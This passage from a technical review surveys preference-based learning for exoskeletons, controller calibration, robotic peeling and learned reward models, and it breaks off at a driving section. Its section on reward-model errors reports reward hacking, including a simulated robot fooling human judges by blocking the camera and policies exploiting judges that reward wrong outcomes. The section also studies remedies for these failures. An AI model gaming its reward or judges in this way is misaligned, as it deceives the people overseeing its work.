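To choose the next gait, the program draws a random set of preference scores consistent with the wearer's answers so far and picks the gait with the highest score. Suppose gait A has a predicted score of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and gait B has 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.5. If the two are independent, B scores higher in about 35 per cent of draws, so the program often tries B even though A has the higher predicted score. As answers accumulate and the uncertainties shrink, the program settles on the gaits the wearer likes.

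Suggested changes give the program more information per trial. When the wearer asks for a longer step, the program records a preference for that step over the one just tried, even though the wearer has not yet tested it. In simulations, these suggestions always sped up learning.

Three able-bodied people used CoSpar to choose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. After 20 trials, each walked with the gaits that the model rated highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three ranked the gaits in the order the model predicted, which would happen 1 time in 216 if they ranked at random. But 20 trials are enough to try all 15 step lengths, so this experiment couldn't show much of an advantage for CoSpar over testing every option. One of the three also used CoSpar to tune step length together with step duration or step width, and the rankings again matched the model's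 predictions.

### Six parameters at once

A full search becomes impossible with more parameters. Six parameters with ten values each give a million gaits, and CoSpar would need a million-by-million table of correlations. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with LineCoSpar. In each trial, LineCoSpar draws a random line through the gait it currently rates best and considers only points on that line and gaits for which it already has feedback. With ten points on each line, it considers at most 68 gaits at the 30th trial.

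Six able-bodied volunteers who had never worn an exoskeleton each completed 30 trials in about an hour. The gait parameters were step length, duration, width and height, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. The volunteers then compared the gait that the model rated best with four random ones, without being told that the test had begun. They preferred the model's choice in 20 of 24 comparisons. Four volunteers chose it all four times and one chose it three times, but the sixth chose it only once, so the method apparently failed for that person.

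Tucker and colleagues also looked for a formula that could replace the questions. One formula favoured gaits in which the wearer's centre of mass stays close to the point where the feet press on the ground. It correctly predicted all of one volunteer's preferences but only between 37.5 and 75 per cent of the others'. Another, which favoured more dynamic walking, correctly predicted all the preferences of two volunteers but only 12.5 per cent of the first volunteer's. Building either formula into the controller would therefore have given at least one volunteer an uncomfortable gait.

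In both studies, the wearer could choose only from a limited range of gaits designed to be stable. This limit protects the wearer from a bad answer, as long as the model used to compute the gaits is accurate enough. The participants could all walk unaided, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences.

### Tuning the push at the hip

Lighter exoskeletons add torque to the wearer's own movement. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, tuned the size, timing and rise time of the push in each direction, six parameters in all. Eight healthy people walked on a treadmill and compared 12 pairs of torque profiles, trying each for 20 seconds, while the exoskeleton's own controller ran at 500 Hz. The program learned a reward that was a weighted sum of the six parameters.

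Such a reward is always highest at one end of a parameter's range, so it cannot represent a wearer who likes a medium push best. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that all eight people ended up with a backward push of the thigh that peaked near the earliest time allowed. They may have wanted that timing or an even earlier push, or the straight-line reward may have exaggerated a milder preference.

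To check the results, Ramella and colleagues asked participants to compare their preferred profile with altered versions of it. Most still chose the original, but the check failed for four of the eight participants when the rise times were changed. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people are less sensitive to rise time when the peak comes at the right moment. Twelve answers may also be too few to estimate six weights reliably. Participants tended to choose profiles in which the motor spent less of its power working against their movement. Sensors can measure this, so part of what participants preferred could go into an ordinary cost function.

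In August 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, used a Gaussian process to tune six numbers that define the timing and height of three points on the torque curve. Their program picks the setting with the highest value of

predicted liking + √β × uncertainty

For gaits A and B above, β = 2.5 gives scores of 1.16 and 1.59, so the program would try B. With β = 0.1, the scores are 1.03 and 0.96, so it would try A. The program uses a larger β to choose one gait in each pair, so that it explores, and a smaller β to choose the other. It also draws most of its candidates from near the settings the wearer has liked so far.

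Five able-bodied people made 20 comparisons at each of three walking speeds. They then preferred the resulting profile to a random one 90.7 per cent of the time. They chose the random profile more often when it resembled the tuned one.

| Study | Participants | Parameters | Trials or comparisons | Validation test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, CoSpar | 3 | 1 | 20 trials | Rank three gaits blind | All three rankings matched |
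| Tucker and colleagues, LineCoSpar | 6 | 6 | 30 trials | Tuned gait against random gaits | 20 of 24 |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 12 comparisons | Tuned profile against altered versions of it | Failed for four people when rise times changed |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 6 | 20 comparisons per speed | Tuned profile against random profiles | 90.7% |

The success rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because an altered version of someone's favourite profile is harder to beat than a random profile. Beating random settings shows that the program learned something, but a sensible default might beat them too.

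The same caution applies to the energy savings. In treadmill tests, the powered exoskeleton of Liu and colleagues reduced energy use by 14.5 to 15.4 per cent compared with wearing it switched off. Compared with not wearing it, which matters more to a potential user, the reduction was 8.6 to 13.0 per cent. On an 800-metre outdoor route, it was 4.5 per cent. Only two or three people took part in these tests, and the researchers did not measure energy use with a standard, untuned profile. The tests therefore show that the exoskeleton saved energy, but not how much of the saving came from asking people what they preferred. In a separate test with two people, muscle activity was 19 to 23 per cent higher with random profiles than with the tuned ones.

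The motors of this exoskeleton cannot measure the torque that reaches the wearer, so the inner-loop controller estimates it from the movement and a model of the device. Liu and colleagues prove that the difference between the desired and actual torque shrinks exponentially if the model is right and the torque changes slowly compared with the estimation error. The second assumption holds only approximately during walking, because the torque changes throughout every stride. The proof does not cover comfort or whether the wearer will stay upright.

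### Picking the better test run

Model predictive control needs cost-function weights and settings such as the planning horizon and the time between decisions. In *Preference-based MPC calibration*, Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) tuned these by showing an engineer two test runs at a time and asking which was better.

Their program scores each combination of settings using smooth curves centred on the combinations already tested. It fits the curves so that the winner of each comparison scores lower than the loser by a set margin, with some slack for contradictory answers. It then picks settings that have a low predicted score or lie far from earlier ones, and the engineer compares the new run with the best so far.

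The first author acted as the engineer in two simulated cases, each with 50 runs and 49 comparisons. In one, the controller had to lower the concentration of a chemical in a reactor quickly without changing the coolant temperature too sharply. For comparison, the researchers wrote a formula for good performance and let a program optimise it. The results were similar, but finding a suitable formula took several rounds of trial and error.

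In the other case, a car driving at 50 km/h had to overtake a vehicle travelling at 40. The researchers could not find a formula that worked, but the comparisons led to a satisfactory manoeuvre. The engineer followed written guidelines, such as that every calculation had to finish in time and that safer driving took priority when other goals conflicted. In one pair, she rejected a run with large sideways swings even though its steering was slightly gentler.

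In the car case, the selected controller makes a decision every 85 milliseconds. Its slowest calculation took 80.8 milliseconds on the computer used, leaving about 4 to spare, so a slower computer might need different settings. A different road might too, because Zhu and colleagues judged each setting on one 15-second simulation.

The planner keeps its commands, such as the steering angle, within their limits whichever settings the engineer prefers. Zhu and colleagues let it exceed limits on the results of those commands at a penalty, because otherwise the planning problem might have no solution. Some combinations of settings can still make the loop unstable, and the researchers advise stopping such a run and letting it lose the comparison. If both runs are unstable, the engineer can prefer the one that lasted longer. Unstable runs are acceptable in a simulator but could be expensive in a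 real reactor.

Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021) designed *C-GLISp* to reduce the number of bad runs. The engineer also labels each run as feasible or not, and as satisfactory or not. To estimate whether new settings are feasible, the program averages the labels of earlier runs, giving more weight to those with similar settings. For example, if there are two earlier runs and the feasible one has three times the weight of the infeasible one, the estimate is 75 per cent. The program then penalises settings with a low estimate. This makes failures rarer but cannot rule them out, because the program needs data from some failures to estimate where they occur. However, the settings are fixed once the search ends, so an engineer can analyse the final controller for stability before using it.

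### Learning the cost itself

Calibration adjusts the settings of a formula that an engineer has chosen. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) instead learn a cost function from comparisons of recorded runs and give it directly to the planner. They fit this cost with the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing the sign because a lower cost is better. The cost can be a neural network, but in their experiments they used weighted sums of squares, as in the linear-quadratic regulator. They also used a formula instead of a person to choose the preferred run in each comparison. The controller's task was to bring three simulated masses joined by springs to rest.

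In one experiment, the simulated judge preferred the run with the lower value of a hidden quadratic cost. In the other, the judge preferred the run that settled sooner and broke ties by choosing the one with the smaller peak force. A quadratic cost cannot exactly express the judge's preferences in the second experiment.

| Comparisons used | Hidden quadratic cost: pairs predicted correctly | Hidden quadratic cost: extra cost of controller | Fast settling: pairs predicted correctly | Fast settling: median time to settle, steps |
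|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 83% | 83.2% | 10 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 36% | 90.6% | 16 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 23% | 93.6% | 9 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 4% | 94.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1% | 94.2% | 8 |

The extra cost is measured relative to a controller that knew the hidden formula. With 1,000 comparisons, the learned controller performed almost as well, although its weights were often quite different from the hidden ones. As with inverse reinforcement learning, different cost functions can lead to nearly the same behaviour.

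The results for fast settling are more worrying. With 20 comparisons, the learned cost predicted the judge's answers better than random weights did, but the resulting controller took longer to settle. A cost can rank the recorded runs well and still be a poor guide for a planner, which searches all possible movements for the one with the lowest cost. The improvement at 1,000 comparisons required much larger forces, with an average peak of 2.38 compared with 0.52 for random weights. Krupa and colleagues had capped forces at 1 in the other experiment but removed the cap for this one.

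Learning the cost leaves the planner's constraints in place, so even a badly learned cost cannot make the planner choose a force above the maximum. This protection depends on the model of the dynamics and on there being a plan that satisfies the constraints. Krupa and colleagues state that a general learned cost does not guarantee stability. For example, a car's speed could oscillate between 18 and 22 m/s indefinitely without exceeding a limit of 25 m/s. An engineer could restrict the learned cost to a form with a known stability proof, but it could then express fewer preferences.

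### Peeling with a knife

A good cost function would not be enough for MPC in a task such as peeling a potato with a knife, because nobody has an accurate model of how the blade moves through the skin. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) used a learned policy to guide the knife, a conventional controller to handle contact, and human judgments to improve the policy.

The conventional part is impedance control, which makes a robot arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a moving target:

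force = k × (target position − actual position) + d × (target speed − actual speed)

Here k is the stiffness and d is the damping. If the potato's surface holds the knife 5 mm away from its target, a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre makes the knife press with 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. With a stiffness of 20,000, it presses with 100 newtons and cuts deep into the flesh. A softer arm tolerates errors in the planned path but follows that path less exactly.

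Lin and colleagues' controller applies this idea to the arm's seven joints and runs at 500 Hz. When the measured torque differs from the commanded torque, the controller also shifts an internal reference position, so the arm gives way under sustained contact. The learned policy uses two cameras and a force sensor to choose a new target ten times a second, so the controller makes 50 adjustments between targets.

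The policy first learned by behaviour cloning. A person steered the arm with a desktop controller for 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. Guiding the arm by hand was faster, at about 14 seconds per successful stroke instead of 46, and gave good peels. But when the robot replayed ten of these movements, every attempt failed, because the person's hand had softened the contact and the recorded positions did not capture this. Steering through the impedance controller avoids the problem because the robot uses the same controller when it works alone.

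### Two kinds of label for one peel

One expert annotator then labelled the recorded strokes, assigning one of six thickness categories to each half-second and a score from 0 to 9 to the whole peel. The thickness labels show where a stroke went wrong, while the overall score covers qualities such as smoothness and length. Because the annotator worked from recordings, reaction time did not matter.

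A table converts these labels to rewards between 0 and 1. For an apple, ideal thickness earns 1, slightly too thick earns 0.8 and too thin earns 0.3. The program combines the two kinds of label as

r = α × thickness reward + (1 − α) × whole-peel reward

with α = 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. (If the thickness reward is below 0.1, it is used alone.) For example, a moment of ideal thickness in an apple peel that scored 4 out of 9 earns 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.91. The researchers chose α and the tables by hand for each type of produce.

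A reward model learned to predict this reward from the sensor data and the action. It ranked more than 90 per cent of pairs of strokes outside its training data in the same order as the annotator. This shows that the labels were consistent enough to learn, but because there was only one annotator, it does not show that other people would agree with them.

Lin and colleagues then froze the original policy and trained a small network, the residual policy, to add a correction to each of its actions. The training minimises

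loss = average of [w × (c − (a − b))²] + λ × average of [c²]

where a is the action in the demonstration, b is the action that the frozen policy would have taken and c is the correction. The weight w is exp(βr) divided by its average, so actions with high rewards count for more. If β were 2, an action with a reward of 1 would count about four times as much as one with a reward of 0.3. The λ term keeps the corrections small.

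A single situation, considered in isolation, would get the correction c = (a − b) × w/(w + λ). Suppose λ is 0.25 and the demonstrator cut 2 mm closer to the surface than the frozen policy would have. With a weight of 4, the correction is 1.9 mm, and with a weight of 0.25 it is 1 mm. The robot thus moves further towards the demonstrator's better actions. It doesn't practise during this training, so it can improve only if the demonstrations contain better actions than the ones it usually takes.

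### Five apples and five potatoes

Lin and colleagues tested each version on five apples and five potatoes, and counted a score above 3 as a success.

| Version | Apples: successes out of 5 | Apples: average score | Potatoes: successes out of 5 | Potatoes: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5 | 7.1 | 5 | 7.3 |
| Original policy, no corrections | 3 | 3.8 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Thickness reward only | 2 | 3.8 | 3 | 4.0 |
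| Whole-peel reward only | 0 | 1.4 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Weights from a learned critic | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Best-rated steps only, equally weighted | 0 | 1.0 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Original policy retrained directly | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | 3.0 |
| New policy trained from scratch | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 |

The gain in success over the original policy is two apples and one potato. With five successes in five attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is 57 to 100 per cent, and with three in five it is 23 to 88 per cent. The higher average scores make a real improvement more plausible, especially on apples. The evidence for keeping the original policy frozen is stronger, since direct retraining failed on every apple. Lin and colleagues think the frozen policy preserves the contact skills that the other versions had to relearn from limited data.

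On apples, using thickness alone as the reward reduced the successes from five to two, even though thickness makes up 85 per cent of the combined reward. Either the remaining 15 per cent matters a great deal or chance accounts for part of the difference, and five attempts are too few to tell which.

The impedance controller limits the damage from small errors in the policy's targets, but it cannot detect a bad target. If the residual policy commands a deeper cut, the controller will press harder. The λ term discourages large corrections during training but doesn't set a maximum, and there is no stability proof for the policy and controller together. An engineer could cap the corrections or add a safety filter, which checks commands before they reach the motors.

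A soft arm also cannot make up for produce that behaves very differently from what the policy was trained on. The apple policy succeeded in nine of ten attempts on pears and the cucumber policy in five of ten on courgettes, but Lin and colleagues also show the cucumber policy failing on an apple.

On the annotator's scale, a thin strip of medium length scores 8 and a long thick one scores 7. A cook in a hurry might prefer the long strip. To suit that cook, the researchers would have to change the scores and retrain the reward model and the corrections, but they could keep the original policy and the impedance controller.

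## Errors in learned rewards and automated judges

The reward model for peeling ranked more than 90 per cent of pairs of strokes in the same order as its annotator. Researchers calculate such figures from existing recordings, but training then moves the policy towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest. That behaviour may be so rare in the recordings that scoring it wrongly barely affects the reward model's measured accuracy.

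### One overrated behaviour

Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a shelf. It may succeed, miss the shelf, or hold the mug just in front of the shelf, where the camera can't show that the mug is still in the gripper.

| Result | Share of the original policy's attempts | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| Missed | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| Held in front | 1% | 0 | 3 |

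Only one failure in 70 involves holding the mug in the air, so the reward model ranks a success above a failure 98.6 per cent of the time. A policy that maximises the predicted reward will still hold the mug there on every attempt.

Designers often limit this by keeping the new policy close to one they trust. The program then maximises

average predicted reward − β × average of log(new share / original share)

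where β sets the strength of the limit. The best policy multiplies each original share by exp(predicted reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| β | Placed | Missed | Held in front | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 71.3% | 22.2% | 6.5% | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 77.6% | 3.3% | 19.1% | 2.13 | 1.55 |
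| 0.25 | 35.5% | 0.03% | 64.5% | 2.64 | 0.71 |
| 0 (no limit) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The predicted reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises and then collapses. As β falls to 0.5, successes and held mugs both become more common and misses less common, so an engineer who checked only the success rate would see nothing wrong.

### Behaviour outside the training data

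If the reward model overrates held mugs because its training data included few of them, the direct remedy, as with the endless volleys in Pong, is to have people keep comparing attempts by the current policy.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If three models give the held mug 3, 1 and −1, the score used is −1, so the policy is not rewarded for choosing it. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this on language models in 2023, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. When a program picked the best of many answers, this kind of cautious scoring almost eliminated the decline in true quality and improved results by up to 70 per cent. With reinforcement learning, it reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented the decline.

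An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. If all three models learned from judgments based on the view from the same badly placed camera, they may all give the held mug a 3.

### Judges who see too little

People can also mistake failure for success. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, and the people judging the video thought it had grasped the object. More human comparisons of video from the same camera would have repeated the error.

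The researchers added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They reported that this solved the problem but gave no success rates. A second camera or a force sensor in the gripper could also show whether the hand is holding anything.

### Features that accompany good behaviour

A reward model can also go wrong when the judges see everything and answer correctly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models that were trained on 52,326 comparisons and predicted new choices accurately, but produced poor behaviour when used for training. A simulated arm meant to scratch an itch kept its tip near the right place while turning its last section in circles. The reward model had correctly learned that another kind of flailing was worse than scratching, but it also gave spurious weight to the movement of two joints.

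The learned reward rated this policy above one trained on the true reward. Tens of thousands of comparisons did not rule out the wrong explanation.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a reason to each comparison. In their simulated tasks, a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in each task is always the same colour, so the reward model can predict every choice from colour alone.

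Their program converts a recording into a list of numbers φ, and the reason "the cube is larger" into another list ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

φ(along) = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) × ψ

φ(rest) = φ − φ(along)

Each part contributes to the reward. Training requires the part along ψ to explain the person's choice and penalises any difference in reward between the remainders of the two recordings. This makes it harder for the model to attribute a choice to colour when the person chose based on size.

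The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often reward models that learned from images still preferred the correct recording.

| Task | Comparisons from that task only | Comparisons from four tasks | Four tasks, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 5% | 59% | 98% |

After the swap, the accuracy of the single-task model for picking up fell from 83 to 17 per cent, as one would expect if the model relied almost entirely on colour.

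Average accuracy across the tasks rose by 38 points when the model learned from all four and by another 28 when it also got reasons. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so training on all four already weakened the shortcut even without reasons. When the models received positions instead of images, the reasons helped less, and accuracy on the pulling task fell from 91 to 86 per cent.

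Not every comparison needs a reason. When the model took positions as input and only a quarter of the comparisons included reasons, its accuracy on picking up was 78 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a single-task model without reasons. However, a program generated all the choices and reasons, and a real annotator may give a vague reason or not know what prompted the choice. *PREDILECT* (2024), an earlier method that also adds text to comparisons, included real people's preferences in a simulation of a robot moving among people.

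### Judges who disagree

In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked trained labellers to compare chatbot answers, and the labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes and some from differences in taste, and a single reward model trained on their pooled judgements can't separate the two.

Suppose 60 per cent of passengers prefer a fast ride and 40 per cent a gentle one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the fast ride a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy that maximises this reward will drive fast every time, even for the passengers who prefer a gentle ride. The same 60–40 split in answers could come from passengers who all prefer the fast ride but press a button at random 80 per cent of the time. In that case, driving fast would suit everyone. An engineer could distinguish the two cases by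 asking each passenger the same question several times.

Torne and colleagues ask annotators separate questions about speed, care and other qualities, which reduces the disagreement that comes from weighing those qualities differently. They also show annotators whole attempts, because clips from different stages of a long task are hard to compare. But if passengers want different rides, someone still has to decide whose preference the car should follow, or let each passenger choose.

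### Models that score robot videos

To reduce the need for human judges, researchers have begun to use vision-language models, neural networks that take images and text as input. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to score attempts at a task from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

Most of their source videos showed successful demonstrations, so they created failures in two ways. They paired videos with the wrong instructions, such as matching a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put it on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. Adding human-scored attempts from another dataset brought the total to 45,072 training examples. When they trained the smaller model without any of the artificial failures, its average error on the test set rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

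The larger model's average error was 0.67 points on 2,831 test examples, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, the best general-purpose model. One person checked each example's label while seeing the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's explanation, and the researchers discarded the example if that person disagreed. The test set therefore contains fewer ambiguous attempts than a robot would produce, and its labels may lean towards GPT-5 mini's judgments.

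Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, used an existing vision-language model without training it on robot scores. They show it a video with the statement that the robot completes a given task, and ask whether this is true. The reward is

r = log(probability that the model's next word is "True")

The program repeats this for longer and longer portions of the video. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7.

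Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, using a score that combined several such questions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94 per cent of the time. The method is sensitive to details such as prompt format, and can perform much worse when the question is put in the usual chatbot format.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. It estimates progress at every frame and whether the task is complete, and can also say which of two videos is better. To generate comparisons without asking anyone, the researchers paired

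- a successful attempt with a failed one;
- a video that matched the instruction with one that did not;
- a normal video with one in which part of the action ran backwards.

The comparisons let the model learn from failed attempts that nobody had scored. On 976 new recordings, the rank correlation between Robometer's final scores and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the better RoboReward model. (A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one about 0.)

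The three teams also used their judges to train real robots.

| Judge and task | Before training | After training with the judge | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward: put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | 75% with human rewards |
| RoboReward: open a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% with human rewards |
| Robometer: a one-stage task | 20% | 85% | 55% with RoboReward |
| Robometer: a two-stage task | 20% | 70% | 20% with RoboReward |
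| TOPReward: six tasks, partial credit | 20% | 68% | 48% with ordinary behaviour cloning |

In these tests, Chen and colleagues used TOPReward to weight demonstrations, not to guide trial and error. For each task, they gave more weight to the parts of 50 demonstrations in which its score rose. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts, or 10 per task for TOPReward, so small differences mean little. Even the 25-point gap between RoboReward and human rewards on the monkey task could be partly chance.

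Each team's method performed best in its own tests, and the results don't always agree. On their own benchmark, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between TOPReward's estimates and the order of frames in successful videos. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured only 0.40 on theirs. The recordings and the exact measure differed, and TOPReward's sensitivity to prompts may also have contributed to the gap.

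### The wrong drawer

In an independent test in October 2026, Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CriticHack*, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer, using Robometer or RoboReward as the reward. They measured the results from the simulator's record of what had moved, which the reward models had no access to. They then tested several of the policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each reward.

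| Reward used in training | Simulation: right drawer | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: right drawer | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| RoboReward | 23% | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| True completion, from the simulator | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

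Training with Robometer made the arm better at opening the right drawer, but the arm also opened the wrong one much more often. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 14 percentage points higher than after training on true completion (95 per cent interval: about 4 to 25 points).

Robometer's results follow the same pattern as the held mug. It scored a success above a failure 85 per cent of the time, but most of those failures were easy to recognise because little happened in them. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

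Luo and colleagues give a rule for predicting which failures will increase. Under this rule, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube with a decoy nearby, and they used the rule to predict which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the decoy more often. In that arrangement, training with Robometer raised the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 per cent. There was no such increase in the other two.

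Policies trained with Robometer had moved about as far from the original policy as those trained on harmless rewards, so limiting that distance would not have singled out this fault. In the remedy in the table's last row, the program redraws each video before the judge scores it, putting every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looks like progress. This is practical in a simulator, where the program has the position of every object. The policies on the real arm had also learned in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show that the remedy would work during training on real camera images.

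Lee and colleagues had found in simulation that more accurate reward models generally trained more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The drawer results are compatible with this, since success rose. But a reward model's average error is a poor guide to whether it will mistake a particular failure for success.

### Scoring each moment

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 automated judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter recordings, but their moment-by-moment scores followed how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward, for example, was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at noticing when a robot undid its progress.

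None of the 27 judges flagged when the camera angle needed to answer the question was missing; they returned a score anyway. A person who can't see the gripper can say so and ask for another view.

Automated judges are improving. *FLORA* (October 2026) describes a judge with an average error of 0.40 points, compared with 0.55 for the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra and the 0.67 that RoboReward's developers had reported. It detected 53 per cent of the steps at which a robot was failing, while no other model tested detected more than 12 per cent, but it also wrongly flagged about 11 per cent of normal steps. If 5 per cent of all steps were failures, about four in five of its alarms would be false. That could be acceptable for choosing recordings to review, but not for stopping a robot automatically.

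### Cheaper judgments and inherited errors

For a single task, an automated judge saves only a limited amount of human work. In the RoboReward experiments, the robot trained for 6,000 steps in attempts of at most 70 steps, so a person had to score at least 86 attempts, which is tedious but feasible. The saving matters more when a robot learns hundreds of tasks, or needs a score at every step, which no person could supply. When Robometer supplied the scores and determined when each attempt was over, training on the one-stage task took up to 45 minutes, and people only had to put the objects back between attempts.

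Automated judges don't get tired or answer late, and unlike the people who trained the virtual dog, they don't become stricter as the robot improves. But their judgments reflect the assumptions of the people who made their training data. For example, Robometer's progress labels for successful demonstrations rise steadily with time, so if a demonstrator pauses halfway through a task, the pause is labeled as progress.

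Automated judges also make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. Lee and colleagues show Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, giving 5 out of 5 to a robot that had left a drawer closed. Its description of the video had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. It also gave full marks when a toy monkey was still hanging above the towel. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which presents a rival method, a robot told to put an onion in a pot moved an egg instead, and the two RoboReward models gave it 4 and 5.

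All three judges mainly assess whether the robot completes the task. RoboReward's scale describes the final state, and TOPReward checks whether the robot followed the instruction. Robometer's developers note that they did not train it to recognise dangerous situations.

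## Open environments: road driving and safety limits

A public road is an open environment, meaning nobody can list or model all its possible situations beforehand. "Uncertainty" in driving can refer to any of five different problems, and a signal that helps with one can be useless for another.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example on the road | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | A gust pushes the car sideways | Feedback from measured error |
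| Unknown parameter | Four passengers and their luggage make the car heavier | A robust design, or an adaptive controller |
| Unmodelled dynamics | Tyres slide on wet leaves, although the model assumes they only roll | Margins for model error, tests with the real car |
| Unfamiliar situation | A scooter falls over in front of the car | Demonstrations, takeovers and ratings from rare events |
| Unstated goal | Nobody has specified when to cross a lane line to pass a cyclist | Ratings, comparisons and corrections |

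A gust, a heavy load and sliding tyres all move a car off its planned path, so its sensors register an error. Human ratings come too late to help against the gust.

### Following a path

Samak and Kandhasamy (2020), in *Control Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the usual division of a self-driving car's software. Perception works out where the car and other objects are, planning chooses a path and speeds, and control operates the throttle, brake and steering to follow them. One widely used steering law comes from Stanley, the Stanford University car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005:

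steering angle = ψ + arctan(k × e / v)

Here ψ is the heading error, the angle between the car's direction and the path's. The lateral error e is the distance from the front axle to the nearest point on the path, v is the speed and k is a gain. If the car is parallel to the path but half a metre to its left, and k is 1 per second, the law turns the wheels 2.9 degrees to the right at 10 m/s and 5.7 degrees at 5 m/s.

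The heading term turns the front wheels parallel to the path, whichever way the car is pointing. The lateral term then angles them towards the path. For small errors, the front axle approaches the path at about v × (k × e / v) = k × e, which doesn't depend on the car's speed. With k at 1, the lateral error shrinks by 63 per cent every second at either speed.

Near a standstill, dividing by v makes the steering command too large. At 0.1 m/s, the same half-metre error produces a command of 79 degrees. Adding 1 m/s to the speed in the formula reduces this to 24 degrees, and the controller also clips the command to what the steering can deliver. The formula leaves out tyre slip, so the controller follows the path less accurately in hard cornering.

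The steering law takes the path as an input. If a cyclist is riding ahead at 5 m/s in a lane with a solid centre line, the planner can produce a path that stays behind the cyclist, squeezes past within the lane or crosses the line. The steering law will follow any of these paths with an error close to zero, even if the car passes 30 centimetres from the cyclist.

### One recorded path per scene

Many planners learn to choose a path by copying recorded drives. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* that each recording contains only one path per scene, so other reasonable paths have no training target or quality label. Their planner instead trains on several scored alternatives for each scene.

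Average displacement error, the usual measure of a planner, has the same gap. It is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions over the next few seconds. Suppose the recorded driver overtook the cyclist at 10 m/s and the planner stays behind at 5 m/s. After five seconds the two positions are 25 metres apart, and the average error is about 12.5 metres, although waiting may have been just as good. A plan that copies the overtaking but passes a metre closer to the cyclist has an error of only about 1 metre.

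A programmed score can rate paths that nobody drove. *FocusDrive* (2026) trains a planner with a reward that combines collision avoidance, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *WOD-E2E* why such scores fail in rare situations. Calculating them requires the positions and future movements of other road users, which are hard to supply for a flock of birds. The scores also penalise a car for leaving the road, even briefly to avoid a crash.

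### Scoring three ways to drive

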